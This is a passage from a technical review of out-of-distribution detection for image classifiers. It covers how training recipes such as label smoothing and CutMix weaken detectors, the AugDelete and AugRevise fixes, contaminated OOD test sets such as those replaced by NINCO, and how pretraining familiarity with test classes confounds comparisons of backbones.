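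About a quarter of the checkpoints were trained adversarially, which few people would do for an ordinary classifier, so the shares might differ for a more typical set. Still, an interaction this large with the architecture and data held fixed makes comparisons of pretrained backbones harder to interpret, because a change in the best detector from one backbone to another may come from the training recipe rather than the web data.

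### Detectors that suit the plain recipe

Krumpl and colleagues ranked the 21 detectors on each network and averaged the ranks. SCALE, another method that adjusts activations, had the best mean rank, 5.15, compared with 6.54 for GRAM. The two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. MSP was among the weaker detectors.

SCALE did well on average, but its results varied a lot between checkpoints. SCALE, ASH and ReAct all did best, or nearly best, on the original ResNet-50, the network on which researchers usually develop and test such methods. GRAM and fDBD, which uses the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, varied less. Their average AUROC was 1.7 and 2.2 points lower, respectively, than their AUROC on the original network.

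ReAct is an example of how a detector can depend on the training recipe. In a plainly trained ResNet-50, the units in the last feature layer have fairly similar average activations on known images. On unknown images, the activations are lower on average but more variable. ReAct caps the highest activations before computing Energy, which removes more activation from unknown images with a few strong peaks than from known images.

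Mixup and CutMix change this pattern, and the v2 recipe, which includes both, changes it most. The v2 features have much smaller values and vary much less than those of the original network, and the share of activations close to zero is more than a hundred times as high. The table shows the effect on FPR95 when the unknown images come from iNaturalist.

| Recipe | MaxLogit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
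| Original | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Mixup | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| Torchvision v2 | 77.5% | 88.6% |

On the original network, ReAct's FPR95 is little more than half of MaxLogit's. On v2 it is 11 points higher.

GRAM's statistics depend less on the size of the activations, and the earlier layers it uses may preserve simple visual differences that the last layer has lost. Its high rank here is surprising, since it ranked near the bottom in OpenOOD. Krumpl and colleagues used code that follows GRAM's original implementation more closely, so OpenOOD's results may understate its performance.

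A detector that works with many training recipes can still be useless for selective prediction. Krumpl and colleagues measured how well three of the scores separate correct from incorrect predictions on known images. MSP had an AUROC of 84.8%, KNN had 63.2%, and GRAM had 50.0%, which is no better than guessing. GRAM's insensitivity to whether a prediction is correct helps it as a detector, because it separates unknown images from misclassified known images as well as from correctly classified ones, with an AUROC of 89.7% for both. MSP's AUROC drops from 90.7% for correctly classified known images to 67.7% for misclassified ones.

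### Why the newer weights detect worse

Xiong and colleagues added the ingredients of the v2 recipe to the v1 recipe one at a time to find out which was responsible. They trained each version three times, using ResNet-18 on ImageNet-200. Random Erasing, which blanks out part of an image, and TrivialAugment, which applies a random change such as a shift in brightness, don't change the label. Label smoothing, mixup and CutMix do. The remaining ingredients affect only the training process.

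The table gives the average of the near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC, worked out from the supplement to *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*.

| Change to the v1 recipe | MaxLogit | KNN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| Random Erasing | 86.8% | 85.8% |
| TrivialAugment | 86.8% | 85.7% |
| Label smoothing | 84.0% | 86.3% |
| Mixup | 86.5% | 86.1% |
| CutMix | 82.5% | 85.2% |
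| Longer training | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| Adjusted weight decay | 87.2% | 85.7% |
| Averaging the weights during training | 87.8% | 86.4% |
| Full v2 recipe | 82.0% | 86.6% |

Xiong and colleagues blame label smoothing and mixup, but their "mixup" includes CutMix. CutMix caused most of the drop here, lowering MaxLogit's AUROC by about 4.5 points, while ordinary mixup lowered it by only half a point. Ordinary mixup became harmful at higher strengths, and MaxLogit's AUROC was 81.8% at the highest strength they tried.

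Augmentations that don't change the label can improve OOD detection. In OpenOOD, training with AugMix raised near-OOD AUROC by 1.5 points for MSP and 4.0 points for ASH.

Xiong and colleagues explain the damage in two steps. The first concerns the size of the largest logit. In a training step on one image, the logit of the correct class changes in proportion to

y − p

where p is the network's probability for that class and y is the target. In ordinary training, y is 1, so the logit always rises. Label smoothing typically lowers the target to about 0.9. If p is already 0.95, ordinary training pushes the logit up a little more, while label smoothing pushes it back down. Mixup has a similar effect, since an image that is 70% dog and 30% cat has a target of only 0.7 for dog.

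Smaller logits aren't harmful in themselves, because subtracting 2 from every image's largest logit leaves the ranking unchanged. The second step is that known images lose a larger share of their logits than unknown ones. Let s be the largest logit on a known image and t the largest on an unknown one, and let the new recipe reduce them by fractions a and b. The known image still scores higher only if

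(1 − a) s ≥ (1 − b) t

When a is larger than b, this condition is stricter than s ≥ t. For example, if the known image's logit falls by 40%, from 10 to 6, and the unknown image's falls by 20%, from 8 to 6.4, the detector ranks them in the wrong order.

Xiong and colleagues measured these reductions and found that label smoothing and mixup did shrink the logits more on known images, while Random Erasing and TrivialAugment barely changed them. The mathematics explains why unequal reductions damage the ranking but not why the reductions are larger on known images, so that part of the diagnosis depends on the measurements.

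*Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) had already found that label smoothing harmed detection at every strength, and more so at higher ones, even though it improved accuracy and calibration.

Earlier results on mixup conflicted. *On Mixup Training* (2019) found that mixup made networks much less confident on unknown images and random noise, and presented this as an advantage. But lower confidence on unknown images helps a detector only if confidence on known images doesn't fall as much. *RegMixup* (2022) tested a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, using photographs of house numbers as the unknown images. Mixup lowered AUROC from 93.2% to 89.4%, but training on the original images alongside the mixed ones raised it to 95.4%.

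### Two ways to repair the network

Since the damage is mostly in the logits, Xiong and colleagues first tried retraining only the last layer, without any of the augmentations. Their method, AugDelete, computes the features of the training images once and needs little computation. Using 20% to 30% of the training images is enough for the full benefit.

The second method, AugRevise, trains the whole network with a different recipe. It keeps Random Erasing and TrivialAugment, drops label smoothing, and uses mixed images as stand-ins for unknown ones. Like *RegMixup*, it trains on both original and mixed images, but it adds a loss that pushes their scores apart. If m is the larger of the two shares in a mixed image, the added loss is lowest when

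Energy of the original − Energy of the mixed image = ln(1/m)

The target gap is ln 2 (about 0.69) for an even mixture and about 0.11 when one image makes up 90% of the mixture. Finally, the method retrains the last layer, as AugDelete does.

The next table gives the average AUROC on ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50. GEN computes a score from the softmax probabilities of the highest-ranked classes, and NNGuide combines Energy with similarity to the nearest training images.

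| Detector | v1 | v2 | v2 with AugDelete | AugRevise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 83.0% | 72.8% | 83.1% | 84.8% |
| Energy | 82.7% | 52.9% | 81.8% | 84.8% |
| ASH | 84.0% | 53.5% | 81.7% | not given |
| GEN | 83.3% | 82.5% | 83.1% | 84.9% |
| KNN | 80.6% | 79.9% | 79.9% | 82.6% |
| NNGuide | 86.7% | 65.8% | 77.5% | 87.2% |
| Classification accuracy | 76.2% | 80.9% | 80.3% | 77.7% |

AugDelete brings MaxLogit's AUROC back to its v1 level and keeps most of the extra accuracy. MaxLogit's FPR95 falls from 84.8% to 63.1%, but this is still 10 points worse than on v1, and NNGuide remains far below its v1 result. Xiong and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the features, which AugDelete doesn't change. They call AugDelete a post-hoc fix, but it changes the classifier's logits, so its benefit should be credited to the backbone in a comparison of detectors.

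AugRevise beats v1 with every detector that has a result in the table, but its accuracy is about 3 points lower than v2's. Part of that gap may come from shorter training, since AugRevise used 100 epochs and v2 used 600. Fine-tuning v2 with AugRevise for ten epochs gave almost the same AUROC with MaxLogit (84.6%) and an accuracy of 79.9%.

ASH's results are a good example of why the baseline matters. Its AUROC falls by about 30 points from v1 to v2, which looks like a failure of ASH. But ASH computes Energy after altering the activations, and plain Energy falls by just as much. AugDelete restores Energy to 81.8%, yet ASH still gets only 81.7%. So there seem to be two separate problems: v2's logits break Energy, and ASH adds nothing on v2's features even when Energy works. (On v1, ASH beats Energy by 1.3 points in these results and by 4.3 in OpenOOD's, so its settings may matter as well.)

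Energy probably fails on v2 because the checkpoint is extremely underconfident. Krumpl and colleagues measured an average gap of 41 points between its confidence and its accuracy. Since v2 is right 81% of the time, it can be overconfident by at most 19 points on average, so its average confidence must be far too low, probably around 40%. If the top class has a probability of 0.4, the other 999 together have 0.6 and contribute more to Energy than the top class. Rescaling confidence scores can repair the same kind of fault in selective prediction.

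GEN can leave out the low-ranked classes, and it loses less than a point between v1 and v2. Someone using v2 could switch from MaxLogit to GEN and get nearly all of AugDelete's improvement without retraining. The v2 logits still contain most of the information needed to detect out-of-distribution inputs, but MaxLogit and Energy are poor ways of extracting it.

Newer recipes can also produce better features than v1. When Xiong and colleagues applied AugDelete to a timm ResNet-50 trained with the A1 recipe, Energy's AUROC rose from 81.8% to 89.6%. That is higher than any result in the table and higher than ASH's average of 87.0% on v1 in OpenOOD.

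### Choosing checkpoints for a control

Even if a detector's gain persists on v1, it may depend on v1's training recipe. Heng and Soh's control used a single public checkpoint, so it cannot rule this out for their selectors. Testing on one checkpoint can also make a useful method look harmful. Müller and Hein's correction for feature length made average results worse on one standard ResNet-50 but helped almost everywhere else.

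A sound control therefore needs several checkpoints trained with different recipes. A reasonable minimum would be v1, a network trained with image-only augmentation such as AugMix, and one trained with label smoothing and CutMix, such as v2. The weights are public, so including them takes little extra work. The paper should also name the exact weights, because "a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K" describes all 56 of Krumpl and colleagues' networks.

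The main argument for using one standard network is that it makes papers comparable, a serious argument given the confusion that Zhang and colleagues found in the earlier literature. If every group chose its own checkpoints, a new detector's score would be hard to compare with an old one's, and groups could pick whichever networks suited their method. A shared model also lets a small group compare its detector with dozens of others without rerunning them.

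Comparable results may still not hold for other checkpoints. When researchers spend years developing detectors on the same weights and publishing the ones that do well, some of those detectors will exploit peculiarities of the weights, even if nobody intends it. Krumpl and colleagues call for tests on many models for this reason. Papers can run such tests and still report v1 results for comparison with earlier work. If researchers agreed on the additional checkpoints in advance, they would have less room to pick favourable ones.

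Testing on extra checkpoints also requires a baseline that works on all of them. KNN beats MaxLogit by 7.1 points on v2 because MaxLogit fails there. KNN is worse than GEN by 2.7 points on v1 and by about 2.6 on v2, so the choice of weights hardly affects that comparison.

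## When pretraining data already contain the test images' classes

A classifier's backbone may have been pretrained on classes that are missing from the classifier's label set. For example, ImageNet-1K has a class for sea lions but none for fur seals, so a benchmark can use fur seals as an unknown class. But ImageNet-21K has a fur seal class, so a backbone pretrained on it has already learned from labelled photographs of fur seals. If a new detector rejects fur seals, it may be good at detecting new classes in general, or it may depend on the backbone having been trained on fur seals.

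A control model trained only on ImageNet-1K removes the advantage of having seen the test classes in pretraining, but it usually differs in architecture, size and training recipe too. Researchers can instead keep the backbone and examine the test images more closely.

### What the backbone may have seen

A class is familiar if pretraining included other images of it, with or without labels. Familiarity could improve or worsen the results. If the backbone learned to group fur seals together, away from sea lions, even a simple detector can reject the fur seals. If it learned mainly that the two look alike, the classifier may call a fur seal a sea lion with high confidence.

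A near-duplicate is a copy of the test image, perhaps slightly cropped or shifted. If the pretraining data include one, the backbone may represent that image unusually well, and the result may not carry over to new photographs of the same class. On known classes, a memorised answer also tends to be right and confident, which makes a selector look better than it is. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near-duplicates of 2.67% of ImageNet's validation images in ImageNet's own training set, compared with 0.14% in a 400-million-image version of the web-scraped LAION dataset.

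Similarity in style between pretraining and test images matters mostly for covariate shift. A model pretrained on millions of sketches will classify sketches of known classes more accurately, so a selector has fewer mistakes to catch, and a detector is more likely to correctly accept these sketches. But the model may also become more confident about sketches of unknown classes, which a detector should reject.

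The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) calls the general problem "OOD information leakage". It also warns that detectors that use phrases containing "no" or "not" to describe what an image doesn't show may succeed because the model learned to recognise the supposedly unknown object in pretraining, not because they can detect that an object is new. That is fine for someone who expects only common objects, but the result wouldn't extend to objects the model has never seen.

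### "Unknown" images that show known classes

We need to check that the supposedly unknown classes are unknown to the classifier before asking whether the backbone has seen them. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of several popular test sets and found that many showed an object from one of ImageNet-1K's classes. The share was 59.5% for Places, 57.0% for Species, 25.6% for Textures and 41.6% for SSB-hard, one of the two near-OOD sets in OpenOOD v1.5.

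These errors penalise good backbones. In one image of a flying fox, a Vision Transformer confidently recognised oranges, a known class, in the background, and the benchmark counted this as a mistake. A ResNet-50 missed the oranges, mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey with low confidence, and got credit for rejecting the image. A contaminated test set can therefore hide part of the benefit of pretraining.

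Known objects in the test images can also make the gain from a better method look smaller. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed these objects from their sample of Species, FPR95 on one ViT fell by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance. The gain from switching from MSP to the Mahalanobis distance was 7.6 points larger on the clean images.

A leak of the unknown class into the detector's reference data can do even more damage. In a test on scanned documents, Balachandran used memos as the unknown class, although the network had trained on memos and the detector's reference data still included them. A nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 0.634, and a more elaborate one had 0.326, far worse than chance. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROCs rose to 0.924 and 0.911. The detectors had been right to accept the memos, because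 the reference data included memos as normal examples. Pretraining on a class doesn't have this effect by itself. An audit of 24 standard pairs of known and unknown datasets found warning signs of such a leak in only one, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and Balachandran attributes that case to the difficulty of the pair.

### Pretraining on a clean test set

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO to replace the contaminated sets. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they checked every image by hand for known objects. They ran up to 11 detectors on each of their backbones and averaged FPR95 over the 64 classes.

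With MSP, FPR95 generally fell as accuracy rose, and pretrained models did better than others of similar accuracy. With the best detector for each model, the networks trained only on ImageNet-1K all performed about equally well, regardless of accuracy. Most of the networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K improved much more. One of these, a ResNet called BiT-M, reached an FPR95 of 40.7% with an accuracy of 82.3%, while the best ImageNet-1K-only network reached 53.7% with an accuracy of 84.9%. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps both by raising accuracy and through the features that networks learn.

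More pretraining data didn't guarantee better detection. An EfficientNet also trained on JFT-300M, Google's collection of 300 million images, had an accuracy of 86.8%, but its best FPR95 was 55.7%. CLIP's best FPR95 without fine-tuning was 67.1%.

The gain from changing the detection method also depended on the architecture. For a ViT, switching from MSP to the Mahalanobis distance lowered FPR95 from 51.9% to 27.5% with pretraining and from 69.5% to 60.0% without it. For SwinV2, the same switch raised FPR95 by 11.7 points with pretraining and lowered it by 6.0 points without it.

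The pretraining advantage may come only from familiarity with the test classes. Of the 64 NINCO classes, 55 overlap with ImageNet-21K and 9 don't, so Bitterwolf and colleagues reported the two groups separately. The next table averages their FPR95 figures over the six architectures that appear both with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining.

| NINCO classes | MSP, not pretrained | MSP, pretrained | Mahalanobis, not pretrained | Mahalanobis, pretrained |
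|---|---|---|---|---|
| In ImageNet-21K (55) | 67.1% | 52.9% | 65.2% | 54.8% |
| Not in ImageNet-21K (9) | 72.2% | 64.7% | 58.1% | 40.4% |

With MSP, pretraining helps about twice as much on the familiar classes (14.2 points against 7.5), as we'd expect if part of the benefit came from having seen them. With the Mahalanobis distance, it helps more on the unfamiliar ones (17.7 points against 10.4). The plain ViT is an exception, gaining 33.8 points on the familiar classes and 24.9 on the others. In either case, most of its advantage remains on classes that its pretraining labels didn't cover.

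Bitterwolf and colleagues saw no substantial difference between the pretrained and other models in this test, and they urge caution because the groups differ in size and difficulty. With only nine classes, one or two unusual ones could move these averages a lot. I trust the test to rule out familiarity as the whole explanation, but not to measure how much familiarity contributes.

Including a class in the pretraining data doesn't guarantee that a detector will flag its images either. A ViT trained to name ImageNet-21K classes recognised 92% of NINCO's Galápagos fur seals as fur seals. Yet the pretrained ViT with the Mahalanobis distance, the best combination overall, accepted 98% of them as in-distribution. Either fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K had weakened the distinction between fur seals and the ImageNet-1K classes, or the detector didn't use it.

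### When familiar images are harder to detect

Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, found that out-of-distribution images can be harder to detect when the pretraining data contain similar images, depending on the pretraining method. They froze networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K and trained only a new last layer to classify another dataset, such as CIFAR-100. The familiar out-of-distribution images came from ImageNet's validation and test data, so they weren't in the pretraining set but belonged to the same classes and looked similar.

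The table gives results for three ResNet-50s with CIFAR-100 as the known set. One was pretrained with labels, and the other two with SwAV and MoCo v2, which use no labels and train a network to give similar features to altered versions of the same image. The last three columns are AUROC.

| Pretraining | Accuracy | CIFAR-10, MSP | ImageNet classes, MSP | ImageNet classes, Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
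| With labels | 73.8% | 73.9% | 80.0% | 90.4% |
| SwAV | 76.3% | 73.3% | 71.7% | 73.8% |
| MoCo v2 | 71.9% | 69.2% | 49.2% | 34.9% |

On CIFAR-10, which doesn't resemble the pretraining images, the three networks are within 5 points of each other. On the ImageNet classes, which were in the pretraining data, MoCo v2 is 31 points behind the network that learned from labels. Small Vision Transformers show the same pattern, scoring 89.5% after training on labels and 56.6% after training with DINO, the method that DINOv2 and DINOv3 build on.

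Energy beats MSP by 10 points on the first network and loses by 14 on the last. All three networks have the same architecture and were pretrained on the same images, so changing the objective and its accompanying recipe can reverse one method's advantage over another.

Miyai and colleagues explain the difference by linear separability, meaning how easily a flat boundary in feature space can separate one class from the rest. Training on labels pulls the images of each class together. An ImageNet class that isn't in CIFAR-100 then forms a compact group, which is likely to lie outside the regions where the new last layer makes high-confidence predictions. Training without labels leaves the images of a class more spread out, so some land in those regions.

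Their evidence for this account is mostly indirect, and the accompanying figure is a schematic. They also blame the pretraining and not the detectors, which seems only half right. With CIFAR-10 as the known set, MSP had an AUROC of 81.1% on the SwAV network, but DICE, which drops the less important weights in the last layer, reached 98.6%. The SwAV features evidently separated most of the familiar images from the known ones.

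The proposed remedy also makes better use of the features by ignoring the new last layer and computing the k-nearest-neighbour distance on the frozen pretrained features. This raised MoCo v2's AUROC on the ImageNet classes from 49.2% to 100%, and every other network reached at least 99.9% with CIFAR-100 as the known set.

A perfect score looks suspicious here because CIFAR images are tiny and blurry when enlarged, while the ImageNet photographs are sharp, so a detector could separate them without using any information about their classes. A fairer test used Caltech-101, a set of ordinary photographs of objects. Using nearest neighbours raised MoCo v2's score from 85.4% to 96.4% and that of the network trained with labels from 97.5% to 97.9%. The method still helps, but mostly with networks that did poorly without it. It also takes more computation, because the detector has to search the training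 images for every new input.

CLIP had the same weakness when Miyai and colleagues added a last layer for CIFAR-10. With MSP, its AUROC on the ImageNet classes was 61.1%, compared with 95.8% for the ResNet-50 trained on labels. They attribute this to CLIP having probably seen most kinds of natural photograph. But they therefore count all the unknown images in the CLIP tests as familiar, which leaves no unfamiliar set for comparison. CLIP's features may instead work badly with this kind of classifier.

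By contrast, *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that CLIP and DINOv2 beat ImageNet-pretrained networks by a large margin. DINOv2 still did badly on some categories, and the paper suggests that its pretraining data may contain few examples of them. If so, having examples of a category in the pretraining data helps DINOv2, even though it learned without labels.

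### Removing similar images and retraining CLIP

The most direct way to test the effect of overlap is to remove it from the pretraining data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues did this for LAION. They first removed duplicates, which left about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training images. For each image in a test set, they used the features of an existing CLIP model to find the most similar ImageNet training image, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image. The remaining web data was therefore no closer to the test set than ImageNet is.

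They trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on each version of the data and measured its accuracy. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions of ImageNet classes.

| Images removed from the training data | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
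| Similar to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Similar to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Removing the images closest to each test set from CLIP's pretraining data lowered its accuracy by 5.4 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 3.4 on ImageNet-R. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would get about 14% of the sketches right, so the retrained CLIP was still roughly 30 points more accurate. Near-duplicates and close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's performance on sketches.

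They may not have removed enough, though, because deleting the sketches of dogs that resemble a test image leaves many sketches of other things. In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that at least 6.4% of the reduced dataset still consisted of sketches, paintings and other renditions.

This time they trained a classifier to recognise renditions and used it to select 57 million natural photographs from LAION. They compared a CLIP model trained on these photographs with one trained on 57 million random LAION images, using test sets they had cleaned the same way. The model trained only on photographs had an accuracy of 39.7% on natural photographs and 17.8% on renditions, compared with 37.0% and 39.6% for the model trained on random images. Replacing 13 million of the photographs with renditions raised accuracy on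 renditions to 40.8%.

Exposure to the style accounts for more than half of CLIP's accuracy on renditions at this scale, so the small drop in the earlier experiment doesn't mean that CLIP had learned to handle unfamiliar styles. Sketches are a covariate shift for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs but ordinary training data for CLIP, so the mixture with sketches in Heng and Soh's comparison probably tests the two backbones on rather different problems.

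Both experiments measure classification, not selective prediction or detection. A model that classifies fewer sketches correctly will have a higher AURC, but its selector might rank the mistakes just as well. Neither experiment included unknown classes. Running MSP, RLog and a new selector on the follow-up's photograph-only and random-subset models would help show whether the new selector's gain on sketches depends on pretraining on sketches, with architecture, objective and number of images held fixed.

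### Splitting the test images

Retraining CLIP takes days on several powerful processors, while splitting the test images takes much less computation. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) splits them in a neighbouring field, domain generalisation. Researchers in that field fine-tune a model on several kinds of image, such as photographs and clip art, and test it on a kind left out of the fine-tuning, such as sketches. Reported results had improved a lot, but the newer methods also started from CLIP, so the field had the same confound.

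Before any fine-tuning, Teterwak and colleagues measured how well CLIP already connected each test image with its correct label:

alignment = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

Here v is CLIP's feature vector for the image and t is its vector for a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". They discarded images with an alignment below 0.15, because many had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, because these often had the class name written in the picture. They called the remaining images "in-pretraining" if the alignment was above 0.21 and "out-of-pretraining" if it was lower. They chose the 0.21 threshold by judgement, near the point where accuracy began to climb.

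All the methods fine-tuned the same CLIP ViT-B/16 that defined the split. The table gives average accuracy over five collections of datasets.

| Method | In-pretraining | Out-of-pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| MIRO | 81.7% | 52.4% |
| MPA | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| MIRO and MPA combined | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
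| Fine-tuning that includes the target kind of image | 91.0% | 75.8% |

MIRO keeps the model's features close to CLIP's, MPA averages the model's weights over training, and CLIPood, a newer method, keeps both the weights and the outputs close to CLIP's. On well-aligned images, CLIPood closes 68% of the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and the last row, but it closes 35% on poorly aligned ones, where it no longer beats the older combination of MIRO and MPA.

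Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly use what CLIP learned in pretraining. The table supports a weaker version of this claim, because CLIPood still gains 10.1 points over ordinary fine-tuning on the poorly aligned images, compared with 13.6 on the others. Most of its gain in points therefore doesn't depend on good alignment.

The name "out-of-pretraining" is also misleading, because an image can have low alignment even if CLIP's pretraining data contained similar images. Teterwak and colleagues found that similarity to the nearest LAION image predicted accuracy much less well than alignment did. Poorly aligned images often show the object small or in a cluttered scene, and even the model fine-tuned on the target kind of image is less accurate on them. The split therefore reflects how difficult the images are as well as how unfamiliar they are.

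### Applying the split to selectors and detectors

A similar test of selectors would run the old and new rules on the same backbone, once on well-aligned images of known classes and once on poorly aligned ones. It should use NAURC, because the classifier will make more mistakes on the second group. In CLIP, alignment with the correct label equals the correct class's logit before scaling, so splitting by alignment also restricts the range of the scores under test. Measuring alignment with a second CLIP model trained on the same images, or counting how often each class appears in the captions, would reduce this problem.

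A test of detectors should keep the known images the same and split only the unknown ones, by how familiar they are from pretraining. This requires the true names of the unknown classes, which NINCO provides, but the detector must not receive them. DINOv3 has no text encoder of its own to compare images with names, so testing it would require another measure of familiarity.

Both tests also need a control for difficulty. If G is the method gain, researchers could run the same split on a backbone without the pretraining and compute

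familiarity effect = [G(pretrained, familiar) − G(pretrained, unfamiliar)] − [G(control, familiar) − G(control, unfamiliar)]

The NINCO averages allow a rough test, with the Mahalanobis distance as the new detector and MSP as the old one. On pretrained networks, the gain over MSP is −1.9 points for familiar classes and 24.3 points for unfamiliar ones. On networks without pretraining, the gains are 1.9 and 14.1 points. The familiarity effect is therefore (−1.9 − 24.3) − (1.9 − 14.1), or −14.0 points. In this test, familiarity makes the Mahalanobis distance look worse relative to MSP, though the result depends on only nine unfamiliar classes.

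No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run the full test on selectors or detectors. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) comes fairly close. It compares how well different image-text models recognise the same concepts, but it doesn't compare detection rules. Its approach would suit the first step of such a test, because each backbone needs its own split.

The 2025 survey recommends a simpler solution: testing on specialised images, such as pathology slides or satellite photographs, that overlap less with web data. Krumpl and colleagues tested three CLIP-based detectors on their industrial photographs of almond products and concluded that CLIP can't be a universal solution. But even after they tuned the text descriptions, CLIP classified only 34.7% of the known almond products correctly. Specialised images make both the known and unknown classes unfamiliar, so a detector may fail because the backbone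 can't recognise the known ones.
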